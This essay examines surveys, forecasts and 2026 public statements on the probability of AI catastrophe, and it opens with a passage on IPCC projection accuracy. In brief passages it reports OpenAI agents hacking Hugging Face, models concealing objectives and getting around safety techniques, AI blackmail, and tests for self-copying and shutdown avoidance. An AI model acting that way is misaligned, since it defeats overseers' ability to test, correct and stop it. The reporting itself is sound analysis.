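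The evidence is weaker than the number of comparisons suggests, because several of them used much of the same data over short periods. The results were also mixed. Temperatures had risen about as fast as projected, and the IPCC's first report, from 1990, had projected too much warming. The 2007 report was slightly more alarming about hurricanes than a later review by ten specialists. The 2007 report also included a claim, since retracted, that Himalayan glaciers could vanish by 2035, but that error was in the volume on impacts, and Brysse and colleagues focused mainly on the physical science volume.

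One of their examples of underestimation was that carbon dioxide emissions were following the highest scenarios. That example now looks much less convincing because emissions later grew more slowly.

The case that the IPCC understates risk is strongest for ice sheets. Some past and present IPCC authors argued in 2020 that the ice sheets were far more likely to lose more ice than projected than to lose less, according to ICCI's *Sea-level Rise by 2100 Could Exceed IPCC Projections Under High Emissions Scenarios*. In 2025, Torbjörn Törnqvist and colleagues checked the IPCC's mid-1990s projections and found that the sea had risen by about 9 cm in 30 years, against a projected 8 cm. The projections had underestimated the ice sheets' contribution by more than 2 cm, but errors in the other direction had offset most of that shortfall. A planner could reasonably add an allowance for faster ice loss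 based on this record, but it does not justify raising every figure the IPCC publishes.

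## Surveys and forecasts of AI catastrophe

Most published probabilities of an AI catastrophe come from surveys of AI researchers and from panels of forecasters. Typical answers run from about 0.1% to 70%. They vary partly because respondents disagree, and partly because organizers asked about different disasters, periods and assumptions and summarized the answers in different ways.

The largest AI survey gave every answer equal weight, whereas Jonathan Bamber's team tested its ice-sheet experts on questions with known answers and ignored those who scored worst.

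### The survey behind the 5% figure

Katja Grace leads AI Impacts, a research project that has surveyed AI researchers since 2016. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart et al., 2024) reports the results of the project's largest survey, conducted in October 2023. Grace and her colleagues invited about 20,000 people who had recently published at leading AI conferences or in a leading journal. About 18,500 of the addresses worked, and 2,778 people took part, a response rate of 15%. The invitations offered $50 and described the subject vaguely, so that people worried about AI would be no more likely than others to reply.

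Each participant received one of three questions, at random, about "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species".

| Cause named in the question | Answers | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Future AI advances | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% |
| Future AI advances, within the next 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% |
| Human inability to control future advanced AI | 661 | 10% | 19.4% |

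A journalist could truthfully report the first row as 5%, the median, or as 16%, the mean. The mean is higher because a minority of researchers gave very high probabilities.

Extinction through losing control of AI can't be likelier than extinction from AI in general, because it is only one way AI could cause extinction. Yet the median estimate was 10% when the question specified losing control and 5% when it didn't. Researchers tend to answer in round numbers, so a small shift in opinion can move a median from 5% to 10%. But the mean was also about three percentage points higher, which chance would not easily explain. Researchers may have given higher estimates because naming a mechanism made the disaster easier to imagine.

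Participants also answered a broader question, which assumed that machines would one day do every task better and more cheaply than people. They divided 100% among possible long-run effects, from extremely good to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". The extremely bad category includes extinction, so its probability should have been at least as high as in the narrower questions. The median was again 5%, but the mean was only 9%. Having to leave room for good outcomes may have lowered the highest answers.

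In its *FAQ* on the survey's methods, AI Impacts argues that the 5% figure is robust because four differently worded questions gave similar medians. These medians do show that the typical respondent thinks the risk is more than negligible, but they are much less informative about the average, which ranged from 9% to 19% across the questions.

Wording mattered even more when Grace and colleagues asked about dates. Researchers gave a 50% chance that machines would outperform people at every task by 2047 and in every occupation by 2116, though the two events are nearly the same. Grace and colleagues also cite an experiment in which college graduates gave estimates of existential risk from AI that were almost a million times lower if they first saw example odds of rare events. The effect on AI researchers may be smaller because they have more practice with numbers.

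### Who answers

A survey with a 15% response rate can mislead if the other 85% think differently. In the peer-reviewed version of the paper, Sandkühler, Stewart and colleagues found that most groups of researchers had replied at similar rates. This reduces the concern that some identifiable groups were overrepresented, but it doesn't rule out that people interested in the future of AI were more likely to take part.

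Even a perfect sample of AI researchers would be biased. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) warns that surveys may overrepresent people who are optimistic about the field, since optimists are more likely to choose it as a career. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) found that many skilled AI researchers knew little about the main ideas in AI safety. But safety specialists may have chosen their subject because they were already worried, so surveying only them could bias the results toward pessimism.

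Machine learning researchers' median estimate of the risk from AI has been surprisingly stable. According to AI Impacts' *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?*, they put a 5% chance on an extremely bad outcome in both 2016 and 2022, although the median answer to a similar question in another survey was 2%. Between 2022 and 2023, their forecast of when machines would have an even chance of outperforming people at every task became 13 years earlier, but the median risk stayed at 5%. Either researchers thought earlier arrival made little difference to the danger, or many of them were giving a conventional small number.

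AI Impacts repeated the survey in 2024 and called its results *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers: uncertain, unsafe, and sooner than we thought*. The writer Richard Hanania, in *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?*, gives figures from a December 2024 survey that is probably this one. A quarter of researchers put the probability of extinction or extreme disempowerment at 1% or less, half at 10% or less, and a quarter at 25% or more. In 2023 the median was 5% on one question and 10% on the question about losing control, so comparing the two years means little unless both surveys used the same wording.

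### Forecasters who tried to persuade one another

A survey records what people think when they answer it. The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies methods of prediction, wanted to know whether argument would bring people's answers closer together, so it ran a forecasting tournament from June to October 2022. *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* describes the tournament, which brought together experts in fields relevant to existential risk and "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate short-term predictions.

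Experts and superforecasters made forecasts alone and in teams, and tried to persuade one another. By the end, the median expert still gave a 12% chance that AI would kill more than a tenth of humanity within some five-year period by 2100, while the median superforecaster gave about 2%. For human extinction caused by AI, the figures were 3% and 0.38%.

The Forecasting Research Institute then ran a smaller study in April and May 2023 with 22 people chosen because they disagreed about AI risk. *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk* describes a "concerned" group of eleven experts and a "sceptical" group of nine superforecasters and two experts. Both groups read material about AI risk and discussed it with people from the other side. They also looked for questions that would be resolved by 2030 and whose answers would change their minds.

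The median concerned participant's estimate of the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 fell from 25% to 20%, while the median sceptic's rose from 0.1% to 0.12%. The concerned estimate was 250 times the sceptical one at the start and still about 170 times at the end. One of the best test questions was whether independent evaluators would find, before 2030, that an AI system could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid shutdown. The institute expected the answer to close only about 5% of the gap between the two groups.

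The two groups' forecasts were much closer on a broader question. The sceptics gave a 30% chance, and the concerned group 40%, that AI would cause extinction, a large fall in population or very low well-being within the next thousand years. Much of their dispute was therefore about how soon and how completely things might go wrong, which a headline contrasting 0.12% with 20% does not show.

### Two ways to average 0.1% and 25%

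Someone who wants one number from the 2023 study has to pool the groups' figures. The arithmetic mean of the starting figures is

(0.1% + 25%) / 2 ≈ 12.6%

Another common method averages the odds. A probability p has odds of p / (1 − p), so 25% is 1 to 3 and 0.1% is 1 to 999. The geometric mean of these odds is

√(1/3 × 1/999) ≈ 1/54.7

which is a probability of about 1.8%. The two methods give answers that differ by a factor of seven. Neither answer is close to what the median member of either group believed.

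The arithmetic mean makes sense for a reader who thinks one group is right but has no idea which. If the risk is equally likely to be 25% or 0.1%, the overall risk is about 12.6%. The geometric mean suits a reader who thinks both groups have useful evidence, but that one group's estimate is probably too high by some factor and the other's too low.

Each method is also sensitive to a different kind of disagreement. If the sceptics had said 0.01% instead of 0.1%, the arithmetic mean would have stayed at about 12.5%, but the geometric mean would have fallen to 0.6%. The high figure almost entirely determines the arithmetic mean, so worried people might naturally prefer that method and sceptics the geometric mean.

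When forecasters roughly agree, choosing between the geometric and arithmetic mean hardly changes the pooled probability. The forecasting group Samotsvety (2024) uses the geometric mean of its members' probabilities. Its six forecasts for a deadly natural pandemic ranged from 10% to 30%, with a geometric mean of 22% and an arithmetic mean of 23%.

The geometric method fails for the 2023 researcher survey because some people answered 0% and others 100%. A single 0% makes the geometric mean zero however many people disagree, and including a 100% as well makes it undefined. An analyst would first have to replace those answers with less extreme probabilities, and the result would depend on the replacements.

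### Smaller disasters and shorter periods

The highest probabilities from expert panels are often for outcomes much less severe than extinction. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) consulted 272 experts in late 2025 about 24 kinds of AI risk over the five years to late 2030. They defined a catastrophe as, for example, more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in financial losses, or comparable damage to something like democracy.

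The panel gave at least a 10% chance of catastrophe from each of 18 of the 24 risks if governments and companies took no new precautions. The figure for dangerous capabilities, such as skill at deception or weapons design, was 21.5%. With practical safeguards in place, all 24 risks were above 5%, and five remained above 10%.

NDTV's *Will AI End Humanity?* turned these results into a single "10 per cent chance" that AI would cause catastrophic harm. The panel's answers don't support that figure. The chance of at least one catastrophe can't be lower than the chance of the most likely one, which the panel put at 21.5%. If the 24 risks were independent, the chance of at least one would be at least 89%. But the risks overlap, since an AI system that helps make a bioweapon could count under two headings, so the separate figures aren't enough to calculate the overall chance.

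Saeri and colleagues used the Delphi method, as researchers had with swine flu experts in 1976. The three rounds let the experts clear up disagreements that came from misunderstanding a definition. The main results are averages, each with a 95% confidence interval, which for dangerous capabilities ran from 16.9% to 26.4%. The interval shows how precisely the study measured the experts' average opinion, not how much they disagreed. It would narrow if more experts took part, even if they disagreed just as much.

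The rating scale may also have raised the figures. Experts divided their probability among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, so someone with no idea how bad things would be might have given each level 20%. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that small changes to the definitions could push a risk above or below 10%, and that the deaths and financial losses in their definition may not be equally bad.

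In May and June 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute asked a standing panel of experts, superforecasters and members of the public to forecast several events. The institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports that the median expert gave a 62% chance that by 2050 AI would cause an event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage. The institute called this a "major harm event" and reserved "catastrophe" for the death of more than 10% of humanity within five years. The Delphi experts had treated a $100 billion loss as a catastrophe.

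For that much larger disaster, the panel's figures depended on how fast AI improved.

| Progress in AI by 2030 | Catastrophe by 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow: AI is a capable assistant | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid: AI matches or surpasses the best people | 1% | 5% | 10% |

Both optimists and pessimists on the panel thought faster progress would leave society less time to adapt. They disagreed about whether smaller disasters would prompt governments to act before a tenth of humanity had died.

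The 10% applies only if progress is rapid, and quoting it alone would leave that condition out. A reader who gives rapid progress a one in four chance, and expects slow progress otherwise, should arrive at roughly 4%. Even the 10% is below the 12% that the 2022 tournament's experts gave unconditionally for the same event, so the estimate depends on which experts an organizer recruits.

The Forecasting Research Institute has itself reported a headline figure without the wording of the question behind it. In 2025 it asked its experts what share of the panel would say, in 2030, that the world most resembled the "rapid" scenario. The average answer was 23%. The institute's report presented this as a plain probability until a reader objected, as comments under *Introducing LEAP* show. The institute then restored the original wording. The two measures differ because if every expert were certain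 that 23% of the panel would choose "rapid", the average would be 23% even though they all expected most of the panel to choose something else.

A median also hides how unsure each person is. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) attributes about half of the variation in the panel's forecasts to disagreement between experts and half to the uncertainty that each expert reported. A range based only on the experts' best guesses would therefore be too narrow.

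### An audience, chatbots and a poll in words

In March 2026 Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, spoke at Harvard about his book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) compares the answers 89 audience members gave before and after the event. Kestin and Soares adapted the general question from the 2023 survey but told respondents to assume that AI companies would proceed "largely unimpeded by external intervention".

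The median estimate rose from 50% to 70%. This overstates the change, because people chose from broad bands and the median moved from the middle of one band to the middle of the next. The mean rose only from 50.5% to 56.9%, and 54 of the 89 people did not change their answer. Among those who had heard little about the subject before, 60% raised their estimate and nobody lowered it. None of the ten self-described experts raised their estimate, and two lowered it.

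The starting figure of 50% was ten times the researchers' median. Kestin and Soares suggest several reasons, including the added assumption and the kind of person who attends a talk with that title. People may also have felt some pressure to agree with the speaker. Even so, newcomers' probabilities can apparently change a lot in an hour, whereas those of the institute's well-informed forecasters hardly changed in two months.

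Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, asked 241 language models from 33 developers the survey's general question. Their median estimate was 10.0%, and the middle 90% of estimates ranged from 3.5% to 15.8%. The middle 90% of estimates from the 1,321 researchers who had answered the same question ranged from 0% to 70%.

Agreement between the models is weak evidence about the risk because developers train them on much of the same text, including published surveys. Of the models' explanations, 18% referred to surveys, experts or forecasters. Treating 241 models as 241 new opinions would therefore count the same human estimates many times. Kauk found that more expensive models gave higher estimates, from 7.0% for a typical model at the cheap end to 13.2% at the expensive end. But price is only a rough guide to ability, and this pattern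 does not show that more capable models estimate the risk more accurately. People who rely on chatbots may still conclude that experts agree on about 10%.

Other polls collect no probabilities. Sandle's (2026) *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* reported in November that more than half of the researchers in a new survey favoured slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced AI. The survey was probably a poll of 103 researchers that the news site Cybernews ran in early October. According to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*, 30.4% of those polled found it very plausible that self-improving AI would pose a major risk to humanity within five years, and 33.3% found it somewhat plausible. These percentages are shares of respondents and do not imply a 30% or 64% chance of disaster.

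### What each figure refers to

| Study | Event | Period | Condition | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grace and colleagues, 2023 survey | Extinction or similarly severe disempowerment | No limit | None | Median 5%, mean 16.2% |
| Forecasting Research Institute, 2022 tournament | More than 10% of people die within five years | By 2100 | None | Experts 12%, superforecasters 2% |
| Forecasting Research Institute, 2023 study | Existential catastrophe | By 2100 | None | Concerned 20%, sceptics 0.12%, after discussion |
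| Saeri and colleagues | More than a million deaths, $100 billion lost or similar | Late 2025 to late 2030 | No new precautions | 10% or more for each of 18 risks |
| Forecasting Research Institute, 2026 panel | More than 10% of people die within five years | By 2100 | Slow or rapid progress by 2030 | Experts 2% or 10% |
| Kestin and Soares | Extinction or similarly severe disempowerment | No limit | Companies largely unimpeded | Median 50% before, 70% after |
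| Kauk | Extinction or similarly severe disempowerment | No limit | None | Median of models 10% |
| Cybernews poll | "Major risk" to humanity | Five years | AI can improve itself | Words only |

Four of these studies produced a figure of about 10%, but only two of them concern the same event. The Delphi panel's 10% is for a loss of $100 billion by 2030, and Kauk's is for the permanent end of human control at any time. The institute's 10% is for the death of 800 million people or more by 2100 if progress is rapid. The experts in the 2022 tournament gave 12% for the same event without assuming rapid progress.

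### Have these forecasters been right about AI?

On the few AI questions that have resolved, forecasters have tended to underestimate the pace of progress. In July 2025, AI systems reached the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students. The institute's later review of its 2022 tournament found that the experts had given this an 8.6% chance of happening by 2025, and the superforecasters had given it a 2.3% chance. Kestin and Soares note that in 2021, forecasters on the prediction site Metaculus expected it to happen more than a decade later than it did.

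The experts forecast AI's performance on the Olympiad more accurately than the superforecasters did, and they were also more worried about catastrophe. But the Olympiad result bears only on the speed of progress, so it doesn't show that the experts' 12% is closer to the truth than the superforecasters' 2%. Someone can be right about how soon AI will solve hard mathematics problems and wrong about whether such a system would escape control, whether governments would step in, or whether a disaster would kill a tenth of humanity.

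Waiting will not settle the disagreement soon either. In 2022 the tournament's experts gave a 0.35% chance of an AI catastrophe by 2030, and the superforecasters gave 0.01%. If 2030 ends without one, the experts will have given that outcome a 99.65% chance and the superforecasters 99.99%, a likelihood ratio of about 1.003 to 1 in the superforecasters' favour.

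## Public figures and refusals on AI catastrophe in 2026

In the second half of 2026, several people who build AI had to publicly defend their figures for the probability of catastrophe, which researchers who fill in a survey do not have to do. In July, AI agents at OpenAI had broken into another company, Hugging Face, and in September a researcher at OpenAI's rival Anthropic resigned in protest at the pace of development. Reporters and politicians then wanted to know how likely a catastrophe was.

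| Speaker | Answer | Event | Period | Speaking for |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dario Amodei, head of Anthropic (before July) | 10–25% | Reports differ | None reported | Himself |
| Sam Altman, head of OpenAI (July) | "Very low" | AI wipes out humanity | None reported | Not clear |
| Geoffrey Hinton, AI pioneer (August) | 10–20% | P(doom), not defined | None reported | Himself |
| Evan Hubinger, Anthropic researcher (September) | More than 10% | AI kills all humans | Ten years | Himself |
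| Jacob Coxon, formerly of Anthropic (October) | "More likely than not" | Humanity loses control of AI | None reported | Himself |
| Morgan Dwyer, OpenAI policy official (October) | "I don't know" | "Something catastrophic" | None reported | OpenAI |

### More than 10% within a decade

Hubinger's figure drew the most attention. He leads Anthropic's research on alignment, the problem of making AI systems act as people intend. When Coxon resigned and warned that AI companies were gambling with people's lives, Hubinger supported him and gave his own estimate of the chance that AI would kill everyone. "I personally think it is >10% within the next decade," he wrote, according to Financial Express. He added that researchers did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence, AI far more capable than people. He later said the risk from current models was low.

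The two statements are compatible because the next decade includes models that nobody has built yet. If the risk is 0.1% a year for three years and 1.5% a year for the following seven, the total over ten years is about 10%, although the risk at the start is very small.

"More than 10%" is only a lower limit, so someone who says it could believe the probability is 11% or 60%. How alarming the figure sounds also depends on how it is presented. On the climate panel's scale, "unlikely" covers anything up to 33%, so a 12% chance of human extinction would be "unlikely". At a constant annual rate, 10% in ten years is about 5% in five years, which would be barely enough to put extinction in the same likelihood band as a pandemic on Britain's risk register.

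Financial Express included Hubinger's qualifications that the estimate was personal and that Anthropic had not adopted it. Other reports omitted some of his qualifications. The headline of the Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* presented his lower limit as a point estimate. A summary above the article attributed the figure to "AI safety researchers at Anthropic" and changed the period to "this decade", though the article itself correctly attributed it to one man and gave the period as the next ten years.

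The summary's writer may have combined Hubinger's figure with Coxon's deadline, since Coxon had said that people building AI believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. The earlier deadline more than doubles the implied risk, because at a constant annual rate, a 10% risk over ten years is only about 4% by the end of 2030. If most of the risk comes from future models, as Hubinger's remark about current ones suggests, the figure for 2030 would be even lower.

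Semafor's *How do you price the end of the world?* (2026) left out the ten-year period and the fact that Hubinger was giving a personal view. Scribner's *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) understated the estimate, opening with the news that researchers had acknowledged a "non-zero chance" of extinction within a decade. Almost everyone accepts that the chance is above zero, so the news was that a senior researcher at a leading company put it above 10%.

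### Guesses and changing definitions

Scribner reported Amodei's 10–25% as the chance of a "catastrophic outcome". Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction, the Pentagon*, described the same range as the probability that AI "destroys humanity". These claims differ because a catastrophe need not destroy humanity. Experts in the 2022 forecasting tournament thought AI four times as likely to kill more than a tenth of humanity as to kill everyone. If Amodei meant the broader event, Nolan's wording may have made Amodei's estimate of extinction seem several times higher than it was.

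Hinton gave his 10–20% estimate on CNN in August and immediately added that anyone who estimates such probabilities "is really just making a wild guess", based on "gut feeling". That includes his own range, which he did not offer as an interval that contains the truth 90% of the time, so 20% can't be read as his upper limit. The range still shows that a leading expert considers the danger substantial, which "wild guess" alone would not.

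Yann LeCun, a prominent AI researcher who thinks the risk is small, also called any figure a guess. But he judged AI doom "a lot less likely than a nuclear Holocaust". That comparison avoids a percentage, but people who disagree about the chance of nuclear war will draw different conclusions about how safe he thinks AI is. At the other extreme, Scribner cites the safety researcher Roman Yampolskiy's 99.99%, which leaves a one in 10,000 chance of avoiding disaster. If all these figures are guesses, Yampolskiy's needs the most justification because it allows for almost no uncertainty.

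### Altman's "very low"

On 30 July a reporter asked Altman on Capitol Hill for the percentage chance that AI would wipe out humanity. According to TMZ's *OpenAI's Sam Altman Won't Put a Number on A.I. Wiping Out Humanity* (2026), he called the odds "very low" but would not give a number or a range. He said that anyone who could give an exact figure must be better than he was at statistics or predicting the future.

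That is a good reason not to give a figure as exact as 7.3%, but a weak reason not to give a range. Someone who believes the chance is between 0.01% and 5% can say so without claiming precision. Altman must also have ruled out some probabilities to call the odds "very low", but he did not say which. His audience could reasonably have understood anything from one in a million to one in twenty. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind gave much the same reason in 2025 but called the risk "probably non-negligible". The two men may have had the same probability in mind and described it differently.

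### The question in New York

On 5 October the New York City Council held a hearing on the risks of AI. BetaNYC's *NYC Council hearing transcripts* lists 106 speakers over ten hours. Coxon testified that, on the current path, it was "more likely than not" that humanity would lose control of AI, and that this "could end in human extinction". He gave no likelihood for extinction.

Representatives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta testified under oath. Ya Libnan's *AI researcher warns ‘we are racing to build and grow our own* (2026) reports that the council's speaker, Julie Menin, said all the companies except Meta had agreed to come only after the council threatened to subpoena them.

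KSAT's *AI industry insiders voice alarms to NYC council* (2026) reports that Menin asked each company to quantify the risk from AI "in the worst case catastrophic scenario". Dwyer, answering for OpenAI, said that she did not know and that it did not matter "whether it's 1% or 10% or 20%", because "none of these levels is remotely acceptable". She said companies should not train a model unless they could make "an extremely strong case" that people could keep it under control. Menin called this "flippant at best". Dwyer replied that the commitment to safety mattered, not the percentage.

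Menin concluded that no company there could quantify the risk of a cataclysm, and called the answers "troubling at best". Logan Graham, representing Anthropic, told the council that the company welcomed "smart regulation", according to The Indian Express. By then Anthropic's chief executive and one of Graham's senior colleagues had both publicly estimated the risk, but they had done so as individuals, while Menin was asking companies.

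Her question was also hard to answer well. She specified no event or period, and a company could have answered her request to "quantify" with a number of deaths instead of a probability. She would have learned more by asking for the probability that one company's models would contribute to a million deaths by 2030 if the council passed no new laws.

The companies may have had legal reasons to avoid giving a number. A company whose representative swore that the chance of catastrophe was 10% would find it hard to argue later that nobody could have foreseen one. Japanese courts spent years considering whether a 6% earthquake forecast had obliged the operator of the Fukushima plant to act. Menin had also asked who would be liable if AI caused deaths or serious financial harm, and got no direct answers either. Concern about liability would apply to all the companies, though none of their representatives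 gave it as a reason.

### When the size of the probability stops mattering

Dwyer's answer is correct for some decisions. If 1%, 10% and 20% all exceed the threshold for taking a precaution (its cost divided by the loss it would avert), they lead to the same choice, and arguing about which is right wastes time.

Suppose that delaying AI also delays medical advances, and that each year of delay leads to 20 million deaths. A six-week delay would then lead to about 2.3 million deaths. If the delay also cut the risk that AI kills all 8 billion people by a twentieth, it would on average save more lives than it lost as long as the original risk was above 2.3 million / (0.05 × 8 billion), or about 0.6%. All three of Dwyer's figures are above that threshold.

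On the same assumption, a ten-year halt would result in 200 million deaths. If it halved the risk, the threshold would be 200 million / (0.5 × 8 billion), or 5%. The halt would then be a mistake if the probability of catastrophe were 1%, and the right choice if it were 10% or 20%. Both calculations ignore future generations, and including them could change the thresholds substantially. But the size of the probability can matter when the precaution would itself do great harm.

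The bills before the council were far less burdensome than a halt. Shore News Network's *New York City Council Says AI Existential Threat* describes one that would ban companies from selling or deploying certain models in the city unless an outside body had checked them and a person could shut them down. Anyone who accepts Dwyer's premise should support such a rule if it would work, whichever of the three figures is right. Menin could have used the answer as an argument for her own bills.

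Dwyer's answer is weaker as a standard for OpenAI's conduct. If a 1% chance of catastrophe is unacceptable, the company has to know that the chance is below 1% before it trains a model. An "extremely strong case" that leaves a 1% chance of losing control would not meet the standard. The standard also has to cover a company's models together, because if it trains ten and each has an independent 0.1% chance of causing a catastrophe, the chance of at least one catastrophe is about 1%. Dwyer offered this standard as a reason for not discussing a probability, but OpenAI would have to estimate one to meet it.

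Altman's "very low" is too vague to show whether OpenAI meets that standard. He and Dwyer agree if he meant one in a million, but if he meant 2%, his own company's representative considers the risk intolerable. His answer also covered only extinction, and the probability of any catastrophe, including lesser ones, must be at least as high.

The day before the hearing, Politico published an interview in which Altman said the world should accept "some bad things happening" in return for the benefits of AI. According to Dugan, a Wall Street Journal reporter, Menin asked the companies why the public should accept that. Dwyer replied that some risks were clearly unacceptable but that it was important for as many people as possible to have the technology. Altman may have meant harms far smaller than a catastrophe, but anyone who recommends a trade-off needs to say roughly how large and how likely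 those harms are.

### Describing abilities instead of probabilities

Some experts describe what current systems can do, which they can test, without estimating the probability of a future disaster. According to Scribner, the International AI Safety Report 2026 states that today's systems are not capable of causing humanity to lose control. Scribner adds that AI would first have to get much better at planning over long periods, hiding its actions, evading oversight, gaining access to real-world systems and resisting shutdown.

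People who disagree about P(doom) can agree on a list like this and watch for its items. London's planners similarly track sea level without agreeing how fast it will rise. But a statement about today's systems has to be reassessed whenever companies build better ones. By September, Scribner could already point to AI agents that had acted autonomously and maliciously.

The approach also depends on measuring the abilities. In its share prospectus, Anthropic warned that its models had become better at getting around some safety techniques, including by concealing their objectives. It said that its ability to measure how well aligned they were "may decline as a result". A verdict that current models pose a low risk is less reliable if the models are getting better at misleading the people who test them. Another problem is that neither Hubinger, who said "low", nor Altman, who said "very low",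 gave a number.

### The prospectus

Anthropic published the prospectus on 26 October, before selling shares to the public. In September, Semafor had asked how the company's lawyers would describe a risk that one of its researchers put above 10%. In the prospectus, the company warned of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity* reports that these risks arise if people misuse, replicate or weaponise AI systems, or let them operate with a high degree of autonomy. The company also acknowledged that people had raised the concern "both within our organization" and outside it, according to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Its AI Could Blackmail Humans*.

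Press accounts of the warning quote no probability from it. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes the newsletter thezvi, read the filing closely and found that it mentioned existential risk "briefly only in the passive voice". He thought the company was playing down the danger to look like a normal business. Nolan's article on the filing added Amodei's estimate of 10–25%. Similarly, when the climate panel withdrew its best estimate of climate sensitivity, economists kept using the old one.

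The length of a company's risk warnings is a poor guide to the size of the risk. CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* counts 93 pages of warnings in the 335-page filing. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*, puts the warnings at 69,800 words, compared with 15,600 in Meta's. But Quantinuum, a quantum computing company that nobody expects to cause a global catastrophe, used 50,400. Companies list everything that might go wrong partly so that investors can't later claim they weren't warned. That gives lawyers a reason to include a risk whether its probability is 0.01% or 10%, but little reason to state the probability.

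The probability of extinction makes no difference to some investment decisions. Mowshowitz points out that if AI kills everyone, Anthropic's shares and its bonds will perform identically. A smaller catastrophe is a more practical concern for shareholders, because courts and creditors would still exist afterwards. Anthropic warned that the whole insurance industry might lack the capacity to cover one. To work out how that risk affects the value of a share, investors would have to supply their own probability.

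### What companies and legislators did next

On 30 November 2026, less than two weeks after Anthropic's shares were due to begin trading, Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, an essay on slowing the development of the most advanced AI. He rejected the idea that building AI is like rolling "grim cosmic dice" with a fixed probability of disaster, arguing that the risks depend on what developers and governments choose to do. Without giving a figure, he wrote that nobody can reduce the risks to zero, "but with the right choices, we can make them very small".

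His earlier estimate of 10–25% can be consistent with this. Suppose the risk is 1% if companies and governments choose well and 40% if they choose badly. Someone who thinks good choices are 64% likely would put the overall risk at about 15%. As with future emissions, the role of human choice is a good reason to publish a probability for each course of action rather than no probability at all.

In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (thezvi), Mowshowitz criticized Amodei for asserting that careful work would make the risk small without arguing for it. Mowshowitz accepted that safeguards solve most of the problems with today's systems. But he thought Amodei had to believe they would do the same for future systems, because nothing else would justify Anthropic's strategy of building advanced AI to set an example of safety.

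Amodei also announced that Anthropic had postponed the initial training of its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks, to improve the model's security and alignment. Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) reports that smaller research projects continued, and that the company would wait longer if its safeguards were not ready in January. Anthropic had moved dozens of technical staff to safety and related work and was moving more than 100 others.

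He asked Congress for laws based on five principles:

- Companies would have to assess a model's risks before training it or using it internally, as well as before releasing it.
- A government agency or approved outside body would test and audit models, and the authorities could block one that posed an unacceptable risk.
- Independent evaluators would work inside companies with access similar to an employee's.
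- Companies would wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to improve its successor.
- Authorities could stop the training or release of a model that reached a given level of ability without matching safeguards.

The waiting period is meant to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems design better AI systems without human involvement. Anthropic said it would try a 14-day wait itself, less than a quarter of the shortest period it wants the law to require. The rule on matching safeguards ties action to something officials can observe, like the triggers that critics of the 1976 swine flu programme wanted. The power to block a model also requires someone to decide how much risk is unacceptable, as American nuclear regulators did when they adopted safety goals. Dwyer's answer in New York implies a limit below 1%.

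The sources do not show that the published probabilities produced these steps. Amodei's range was already public when Hubinger gave his figure, and its lower end was as high as Hubinger's number. If numbers alone drove policy, the reaction should have come sooner. Dugan traces the growing concern to OpenAI's disclosure in July that its systems had hacked Hugging Face, and to the string of incidents that followed. In an earlier essay, published in September, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Amodei gave as his first reason that AI had been advancing much faster since the summer.

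Much of the political activity had also begun before Hubinger's post. According to the Los Angeles Times, in July employees of several leading AI companies called for a coordinated slowdown, and in August Senator Bernie Sanders urged the companies to pause. In the week of the post, California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed bills on independent checks of AI systems and standards for AI auditors. State legislatures take longer than a few days to write and pass bills, so Hubinger's figure cannot have prompted them, though it may have made signing them more popular.

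The timing of the November essay also has political and commercial explanations. Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, notes that Democrats, whose leaders had called for AI legislation, would take control of both houses of Congress in January. A company that expects regulation has good reason to propose its own version early. The Los Angeles Times also mentions a cynical view that leading AI companies talk about danger because regulation would make it harder for new competitors to emerge. Rules that apply only to the most advanced models would hinder new competitors less than rules for everyone, but they would still burden a newcomer trying to catch up.

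The Greek newspaper Οικονομικός Ταχυδρόμος's *Anthropic* (2026) notes that this was Amodei's first major publication since the share sale, and that Anthropic had warned investors it would have to balance safety against its commercial interests. The shares rose 5% that day after a volatile first week, so the delay did not visibly alarm shareholders. According to La Nación's *Dario Amodei, de Anthropic, vuelve a proponer frenar el ritmo*, Amodei denied that a safety incident had caused the delay and called it a precaution.

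The delay is some evidence that Anthropic meant what it said. Mowshowitz had concluded from the prospectus that the company would not slow down unless its rivals did, and five weeks later it announced that it had slowed down alone. But a six-week delay is a much smaller sacrifice than a long halt, and someone who put the risk at 1% could support such a delay as readily as someone who put it at 20%.

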